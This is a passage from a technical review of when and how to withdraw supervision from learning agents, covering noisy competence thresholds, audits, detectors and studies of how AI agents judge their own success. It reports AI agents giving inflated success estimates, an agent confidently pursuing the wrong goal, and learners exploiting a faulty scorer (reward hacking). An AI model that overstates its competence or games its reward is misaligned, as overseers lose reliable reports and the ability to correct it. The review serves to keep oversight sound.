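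Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, come close to a formal version of this argument. Their learner has no mentor and can either act or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, and acting earns at most 1. Losses from acting have no limit and can grow with the input's distance from familiar inputs. If that distance is infinite on average, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The same reasoning applies to a learner that abstains for a fixed number of rounds and then acts whatever the input.

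This result depends on extreme inputs and unlimited losses. In this model, the learner also gets no feedback when it abstains, so it learns nothing by waiting, whereas a learner with a teacher can improve during that time. A timer can therefore work well when situations stay similar and mistakes are recoverable, as in many of the experiments with language models and games.

### False exits from a noisy threshold

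A competence trigger does respond to the learner but, as in the earlier example of the slow learner, a lucky run of episodes can set it off too soon. Suppose the trigger requires 70% success and the learner's true rate is 60%. In a window of 20 episodes, the learner passes with 14 or more successes, which happens by luck about 25% of the time. If q is the chance of a false pass in one window, the chance of at least one in k independent windows is

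1 − (1 − q)^k.

The chance of at least one false pass in ten windows of 20 episodes is about 94%. With 128 episodes per window, the learner needs 90 successes to pass, and the chance of a false pass is about 1% for one window and 10% for ten.

If a rule removes supervision permanently, repeated checks make it more likely that supervision ends too early. A ready learner that fails a check through bad luck can pass the next one, but an unready learner that passes through good luck loses its supervisor, and no later check can correct the mistake. Checking a moving window after every episode increases this risk because it adds overlapping windows to the separate ones, which gives an unready learner more chances to pass by luck.

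Designers can reduce false exits by using longer windows or requiring several passes in a row, but a ready learner then waits longer. The table compares three rules with a 70% threshold, assuming the learner's true success rate stays constant.

| Rule | False exit within 1,280 episodes at 60% | Average wait at 70% | Average wait at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window of 20 | Over 99.9% | 33 episodes | 22 episodes |
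| Two windows of 20 in a row | 97% | 87 episodes | 46 episodes |
| One window of 128 | 10% | 250 episodes | 128 episodes |

Requiring two short windows in a row delays a false exit but does little to prevent one over a long training run. The long window prevents most false exits, but a learner that is already at 80% keeps its supervisor about 100 episodes longer than with the shortest rule. This delay matters a lot if the supervisor holds the learner back, but little otherwise.

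Averages over long windows also react slowly to change. An average over 128 episodes describes the learner as it was about 64 episodes earlier. If the success rate rises by one percentage point every 20 episodes, the average is about 3 points too low, which adds to the delay. If it falls at the same rate, the average is about 3 points too high, which can cause help to end too early.

A second condition, such as the agreement condition that Yu and colleagues justify with their gradient argument, can help if it measures something other than success rate. Suppose it holds by chance in 20% of checks on an unready learner, independently of the success rate. Requiring both conditions then cuts the false-pass rate from 25% to 5% for one window of 20, and from 94% to 40% for ten windows. But if the second condition holds in only half of the checks once the learner is ready, it doubles the average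 wait. It also helps less if both measures depend on the same lucky episodes.

A more efficient solution is to stop collecting evidence once the results are clear. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) analyses a choice between two options with uncertain rewards, such as two versions of a website. When the size of the difference is known, a sequential test needs on average about a quarter as many observations as a fixed-size test with the same error rate. The sequential test requires a large observed difference at first and a smaller one as the data accumulate, so an early lucky streak rarely ends it.

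This result supports adapting the stopping time to the data, provided that the threshold accounts for repeated checks. A fixed length works even less well if the designer does not know the size of the difference, because the designer then has no sensible way to choose the length. However, the result applies to options with constant average rewards, and a learner's success rate changes as it trains.

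### Why a clean record proves little

Rare disasters are much harder to rule out than a low success rate. If a policy causes a disaster in 1% of episodes, it still has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 independent episodes without one. A record of 300 trials with no failures is therefore just enough to say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, with no failures in n trials, the upper limit is about

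3/n.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000.

Measuring average success cannot replace these trials, because a policy can pass a high threshold despite occasional disasters, as in the lava example. A policy that destroys the robot once in 100 episodes on average has a 28% chance of getting through a 128-episode window without doing so.

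Repeated checks weaken this test too. Suppose a trigger requires 300 clean episodes in a row. A policy with a 1% disaster rate will eventually pass, after about 1,900 episodes on average. The calculation also assumes that the policy stays the same and that the test situations resemble those it will face without supervision. If the learner keeps training, its policy is no longer the one that produced the record. If the test situations differ, the record is also less useful, since a thousand trials in dry weather provide little evidence of how the policy will perform in snow.

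### Lost feedback after withdrawal

Once supervision ends permanently, the learner no longer sees what the supervisor would have done, which could show that the decision to withdraw was wrong. The learner can still learn from reward, so it may correct a mistake that lowers the reward and leaves it able to try again. But if it never tries a better action, its success rate can stay constant, with no sign that the better action exists.

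The same problem appears in the choice between two options. A learner that tests both and then commits to one gets no more information about the other. Garivier and colleagues prove that, over long periods, the best strategy that commits permanently has about twice the regret of the best strategy that can keep switching, even when the learner uses the data to decide when to commit.

A later check can remove this disadvantage. In *Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020), the learner commits to one option for a long period, then tests the rejected option again before making its final choice. The long period gives it an accurate estimate of the chosen option's value, so the second test only has to estimate the rejected option's value. With this one re-check, the learner matches the best long-run regret of strategies that switch freely.

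The equivalent for a learner that has lost its teacher would be to restore the teacher for a short trial and compare the results with and without it. The learner may need several trials because, unlike the two options in the theory, its need for help can change with its policy and tasks.

Re-checks can only correct mistakes that the learner survives. If the first clear sign that supervision ended too early is a catastrophe, restoring it afterwards is too late. In that case, the supervisor has to remain available and the learner has to ask it for help before acting, as in the models with a mentor.

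## Measurements of how well agents judge their own competence

An agent can ask for help in time only if something signals that it is likely to fail. Most withdrawal rules use a competence estimate as that signal. Researchers have recently compared several kinds of estimate with agents' later performance and found that many were unreliable, in different ways.

### Calibration and discrimination

A well-calibrated agent succeeds at about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success. Its estimates show good discrimination if they are higher for the tasks it completes than for those it fails. The table gives invented estimates for ten tasks.

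| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (%) | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 40 |
| Succeeds? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Every success has a higher estimate than every failure, so discrimination is perfect. But the estimates average 70% and the agent succeeds 40% of the time, so the estimates are 30 points too high on average.

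AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher estimate. It is 1 in this example and would average 0.5 for random estimates. Calibration error is the average gap between estimates and actual success rates across groups of tasks with similar estimates.

Inflated estimates make any rule with an absolute threshold unreliable. A competence trigger that withdraws the supervisor when the average estimate reaches 70% would fire here, although the true success rate is 40%. If the agent works alone whenever its estimate is at least 60%, it attempts seven tasks and fails three. If 30 points were subtracted from each estimate, it would attempt only the first three tasks and succeed at all of them.

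If the agent asks for help on the tenth of tasks it is least certain about, the subtraction makes no difference. The order of the tasks stays the same, so the agent still asks for help on task 10. But it gets no help on the other five tasks it fails, and the ranking alone is not enough to tell that a tenth is too small a share.

Conversely, an agent that gives every task a 40% chance of success, and succeeds on 40% of them, is perfectly calibrated. Its estimates are good enough for a trigger that covers the whole task, but they cannot show where it needs help.

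### Five sources of estimates

| Estimate | What it measures | When a weak learner can look ready |
|---|---|---|
| Success on held-out tasks | Results on tasks kept out of training | The real tasks differ from the test |
| Disagreement among value heads or networks | How far several predictions differ | All of them contain the same mistake |
| Action probabilities | How strongly the policy favours one action | The policy firmly pursues the wrong goal |
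| Novelty detector | How unusual the situation is | The learner has often failed in that situation |
| Stated confidence | The agent's own prediction of success | The prediction is inflated |

**Measured success** is the most direct of these. Apart from sampling error, it is accurate for the tasks tested, but it can become inaccurate when conditions change. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the success rates of three standard algorithms in a grid world under four such changes: the agent starts from a different side, obstacles begin to move, the agent's view shifts by one cell, or the rewards change. In the last case, the penalty for hitting an obstacle drops from the equivalent of 100,000 moves to the equivalent of ten. A trigger based on total reward would then treat collisions as minor, although they are as frequent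 as before.

Even without such changes, a single test can be misleading. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models on each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and many were sensitive to how the instructions were worded. A held-out test should therefore repeat tasks and vary their wording.

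*UNIQ* (2026) treats disagreement among networks as a reliable sign of unfamiliar situations but notes that its size depends on the task, so a threshold tuned on one task may be wrong for another. The method therefore rescales disagreement using conformal calibration, which sets the scale from errors on held-out data. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that uncertainty estimates for values remain brittle across environments. It also checks whether predicted uncertainty rises and falls with the real error in the value estimates, as a competence trigger requires.

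Some agents predict a range of possible total rewards, and users read the spread as a measure of risk. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested these predictions in three simplified Atari games. Prasad found states where an agent's predictions implied that its two best actions differed in risk, then restarted the game from those states 2,000 times per action. Depending on the game and algorithm, the restarts refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predictions. For one algorithm, the correlation between predicted and real differences was within 0.04 of zero in every game. The same method confirmed 97% of predictions in a test environment with known risks, so an insensitive test does not explain the negative result.

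Prasad's audit is indirect evidence about per-state triggers, because it concerns risk from chance events in the game, while those triggers are usually meant to measure a lack of experience. It does show that an agent can play well even when the spread of its predictions gives almost no information about real outcomes.

**Action probabilities** did well in an early test. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) recognized unfamiliar states by the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly over many actions. This method was highly competitive with established detectors in the environments tested. The result does not carry over to an agent with the wrong goal, since the CoinRun agent was most certain while passing the coin.

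For language-model agents, the equivalent is the probability of the tokens they write. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used the average of these probabilities over an agent's last step as a confidence score. Its calibration error was 0.10 on simple factual questions, 0.42 on graduate-level science questions and 0.69 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The score was therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where an agent is more likely to need a supervisor.

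**Novelty detectors** can rank situations well by novelty and still raise the alarm too late. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine, each beginning at step 166 of 500. The table gives averages over all nine faults for four of the eight detectors they tested. The AUROC compares scores after the fault began with scores at the same steps of normal flights. If no alarm came, the delay counted as 334 steps.

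| What the detector measures | AUROC | Delay before the alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 |
| Patterns over recent steps | 0.839 | 49 |
| How rare the state is | 0.730 | 163 |
| Disagreement among networks | 0.720 | 132 |

The detector with the best ranking was the slowest to raise the alarm. Its threshold was the highest score it had given in a set of normal flights, and many of its scores during faults were clearly raised but still below that threshold. Some faults were hard for every detector to catch. When sensor readings arrived late, the best AUROC was 0.697, and a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would also have flagged 85% of normal ones.

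Detectors can also miss changes that only show up over time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that leading detectors could not identify anomalies in which each disturbance resembled the one before. A method that treated observations as a time series could identify them.

Both benchmarks measure whether a detector notices a change, not whether the agent can cope with it. A competent agent may handle an unfamiliar state. Agents may also fail in familiar states because they lack competence, as the learners with the late teacher did in the maze.

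### Stated confidence before, during and after a task

Language models can state how likely they are to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested such statements on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model tried to fix a problem in a software project, and another copy estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, the second copy could read the task and the project's files. During the attempt, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the set of code changes) but could not run tests.

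| Average estimate (%) | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway through | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| After the attempt | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| After the attempt, told to find bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |
| **Actual success rate** | **35** | **22** | **27** |

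Nearly all the averages are too high. The exception is Claude Opus 4.5, whose average fell from 31 points too high to 10 points too low by three quarters of the way through. It must have matched the true success rate at some point in between, but only by coincidence. Confidence fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones, so the drop was little help in telling them apart.

Discrimination was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.64 before the attempt and 0.51 to 0.58 after it. Seeing the patch seemed to make the ranking slightly worse, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model correctly named the main risk beforehand and gave a 45% chance of success, then raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a neat-looking patch that turned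 out to fail.

Asking the model to look for bugs lowered its inflated estimates. In ordinary reviews, 72% of its estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, compared with 45% when it was asked to find bugs. One failed patch added a new field to a book catalogue's search. The model gave it an 85% chance of success in an ordinary review, but only 25% in the bug-finding review, where it noticed that a later step would drop the field.

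For GPT-5.2-Codex, the request lowered estimates by 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, making the model more cautious without improving the ranking. For the other two models, estimates fell more for failures than for successes, which suggests that the search found real problems, but neither difference was significant. A bug-finding review also cost 52 cents instead of 23.

### What a 75% handover threshold would do

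Suppose a designer ends supervision once the success estimates an agent gives after its attempts average 75%. Gemini 3 Pro averages 77%, so it would work unsupervised and fail 78 of every 100 similar tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex averages 73%, so it would stay supervised, but a threshold of 70% would end its supervision too, although its true success rate is 35%.

The decision to withdraw supervision also depends on how the designer asks the agent to estimate its chance of success, although its ability is the same however it is asked. When Gemini 3 Pro gives its estimate before the attempt, the estimate is 99%, which easily passes the threshold for withdrawal. When it looks for bugs before estimating, its estimate averages 62% and the supervisor stays.

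Applying the threshold separately to each task would not help much. Most of Gemini 3 Pro's estimates after an attempt were close to 100%, but only about 20% of those attempts had succeeded. Its AUROC of 0.51 means that no other threshold would separate its successes from its failures either. The designer also could not cancel the overestimate by adding 55 points to the 75% threshold, because that would raise it to 130%. The overestimate would have to shrink as the agent improved, and the designer would need test results to know by how much.

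### Useful for ranking, inflated as a probability

These models are no longer the newest. Rabanser and colleagues tested models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination improved on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. If this continues, absolute thresholds will become safer before agents become good at choosing which tasks to hand over.

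In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report their confidence at every step. GPT-5.1's final confidence report had an AUROC of 0.86 on online shopping tasks and 0.85 on household tasks, but 0.42 on simulated websites, slightly worse than chance. Its calibration errors ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across methods and tasks, and its estimates were too high throughout. Matsnev concludes that such estimates can help rank attempts but need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities.

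A score can rank attempts well for a trivial reason. Matsnev also multiplied the estimates from all steps of a household task and adjusted for the number of steps. The combined score had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, but replacing every estimate with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using only the length of the attempt gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed attempts were longer, so the combined score mostly reflected the number of steps.

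Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, made a similar comparison with four models and attempts of up to 50 steps. The agents' confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the attempts.

Lin and colleagues also point out that an agent can be well calibrated on each step of a task but not on the task as a whole. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right, reports 90% confidence in each, and needs ten correct steps in a row. If its errors are independent, it succeeds about 35% of the time. If they all fall in the same tenth of its attempts, it succeeds 90% of the time. Its confidence in single steps is equally well calibrated in both cases, so a trigger for the whole task needs to be based on how often the agent completes the whole task.

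In Matsnev's main experiment, half of the shopping and household tasks lacked a detail, such as which object to move, and the agent could ask for it. Reporting uncertainty about the request separately from confidence in the next action helped agents ask at the right times. But the threshold for asking did not carry over between models. On household tasks, with a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked for the missing detail in 4% of the incomplete requests and DeepSeek-v3.2 in 98%. At 0.5, the shares were 48% and 93%.

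More detailed confidence reporting may also reduce task success. Average success across all models and tasks was 28.6% with the simplest form of reporting and 27.0% with the most detailed. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents using some of their reasoning to judge the request instead of solving the task.

### How overconfidence could feed itself

A learner's estimate of its own competence can affect the data it learns from. If the estimate is too high, help stops too early and the learner collects data from its own poor behaviour. As it repeats that behaviour, its uncertainty falls, so it asks for help even less. The experimental evidence is stronger for the individual steps than for the whole feedback loop.

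The best evidence that inflated estimates of competence lead to bad decisions comes from Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. They offered language models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. The models could solve about half of the tasks. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts.

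| Link in the loop | Closest evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High estimates lead to too little help | The contracts offered by Barkan and colleagues | The models chose tasks, not supervision, and were not in training |
| The learner collects data from poor behaviour | Ross and colleagues' Mario player, stuck at an obstacle | An expert still labelled the data |
| Uncertainty falls without success | The maze with the late teacher | One small maze |
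| The learner then asks less | The same maze | The teacher was absent from the start, not withdrawn because of a high estimate |

The complete loop is an inference from these results. Failure can also interrupt it, because a learner that receives correct rewards may improve without supervision, and if it doesn't, a trigger based on measured success can detect that. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the models could see the record of their earlier contracts. Several, including the Claude Sonnet models, became more selective and earned more, but even after repeated failures every model still predicted success more than half of the time.

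Agents' estimates of their own competence don't reliably improve as they work through a task, either. In a separate experiment with about 500 programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate after every action, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues saw confidence fall during attempts. The results may differ because Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work.

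One could test the loop directly by training two groups of learners from the same starting point and adding 30 points to one group's competence estimates for a limited period. If the loop exists, that group should still ask for less help than the other after the 30 points are removed, even in states where it fails more often.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each estimate with a success rate predicted from past results. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from estimates to outcomes. For GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after an attempt, this reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas the request to find bugs reduced it only to 0.30. Platt scaling keeps the order of the estimates, however, so discrimination stays weak, with an AUROC of 0.58. Most of the corrected estimates must therefore lie fairly close to the average success rate of 35%.

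Zhang and colleagues train a simple model to predict success from 48 features of the token probabilities over the whole attempt, such as how confidence changes between steps. This can improve the ranking of attempts as well as the overall level of confidence. On the graduate-level science questions, the calibration error fell from 0.45 for stated confidence to 0.10, and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71.

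The method needs results from similar tasks. The table compares predictors trained on the same kind of task as the test with predictors trained on another set of questions.

| Test questions | Trained on | Calibration error, own / other | AUROC, own / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 0.08 / 0.07 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| GPQA | SimpleQA | 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.71 / 0.63 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | MMLU-Pro | 0.03 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.65 |

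The predictor transferred without loss between HotpotQA and SimpleQA, which both test factual knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, it still ranked the questions well, but its estimates were off by an average of 50 points. A rule that asks for help on the least certain tenth of questions would have worked as well as before, but a fixed threshold would have failed. A predictor trained on seven sets of questions together had a lower calibration error on GAIA (0.12) than one trained on GAIA itself (0.14).

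A learner in training creates the same difficulty, because its policy changes with every update and an old correction to its estimates of its own competence may no longer fit. The designer then has to collect new outcomes to recalibrate them. Those outcomes already give the success rate that a competence trigger needs, so recalibration adds little for that purpose, though it is more useful for choosing between individual tasks.

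Recalibration also cannot add information that the estimate lacks. Prasad tried recalibrating the predicted risks and averaging several networks, but neither produced claims that a user could rely on.

### External tests and random audits

Testing the learner alone, with a scorer that does not depend on its confidence, avoids inflated self-assessment. This method assumes that the test resembles later use and works correctly. Prasad's first audit did not work correctly because copying a saved game also copied its random number generator. Every restart played out the same future, so all real risk seemed to disappear. The error was noticed only because a game with random events had become predictable.

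After withdrawing supervision, a designer can keep testing the learner with random audits, in which a supervisor checks a small share of its episodes. The episodes must be chosen at random because checking only the least certain ones would miss confident mistakes. The evidence for audits is indirect. Random requests for help did well in YRC-Bench and CoinRun, and the algorithm by Plaut and colleagues relies partly on such requests. Experiments are still needed to measure the effect of audits after supervision is withdrawn during training.

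Suppose a learner works alone for 1,000 episodes and a supervisor audits 5% of them. If the learner's success rate has dropped from 70% to 50%, the 50 audits should show about 25 successes instead of 35, which is a fairly clear warning. But 50 audits could easily miss a rare disaster, so audits suit failures that are common and repairable. The auditor must also be able to recognize failures that the learner's own estimate missed.

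### Re-engagement

An alarm or a failed audit is useful only if the supervisor can return in time to make a difference. In Mittag and colleagues' tests, the detector with the highest AUROC would have brought a supervisor back after an average of 272 steps, when more than 80% of the time after the fault had passed. The detector based on recent patterns would have done so after 49 steps. The faster detector would usually be the better choice for bringing a supervisor back during an episode, despite its slightly lower AUROC.

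Yu and colleagues restored the teacher only for a learner that was ready to work alone. A more informative experiment would deliberately withdraw the teacher too early, then compare learners that get it back after a failed audit, after a fixed delay or never. The teacher's return should not depend on the competence estimate that caused the early withdrawal, since an inflated estimate would also prevent the return.

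### When the reward is wrong

All of these remedies need a correct record of success. Suppose a learner succeeds in 40% of its attempts, but the automatic scorer counts half of its failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 70%. A trigger set at 70% fires, recalibration adjusts the learner's estimates to the false rate, and audits that use the same scorer reveal no error. Training can make this worse by rewarding the failures that the scorer accepts.

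Benchmark errors that mark correct answers wrong make a good agent look overconfident. In the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, 24 of 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys, so they based their results on the other 26. Calibration looked better on those 26 because agents no longer lost credit for confident answers that were right. A withdrawal rule based on all 50 tasks could have kept a supervisor in place too long.

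Uncertainty estimates do not reliably reveal a faulty reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines disagreement among value networks with disagreement among human ratings, and makes the agent more cautious where either is high. The method must assume that the reward is never badly wrong where uncertainty is low. But if every rater overlooks the same flaw, the ratings agree, and networks trained on them can agree too. Finding such a flaw requires a check that does not rely on the reward, such as having people inspect a random sample of the learner's finished work to see whether it is what they wanted.
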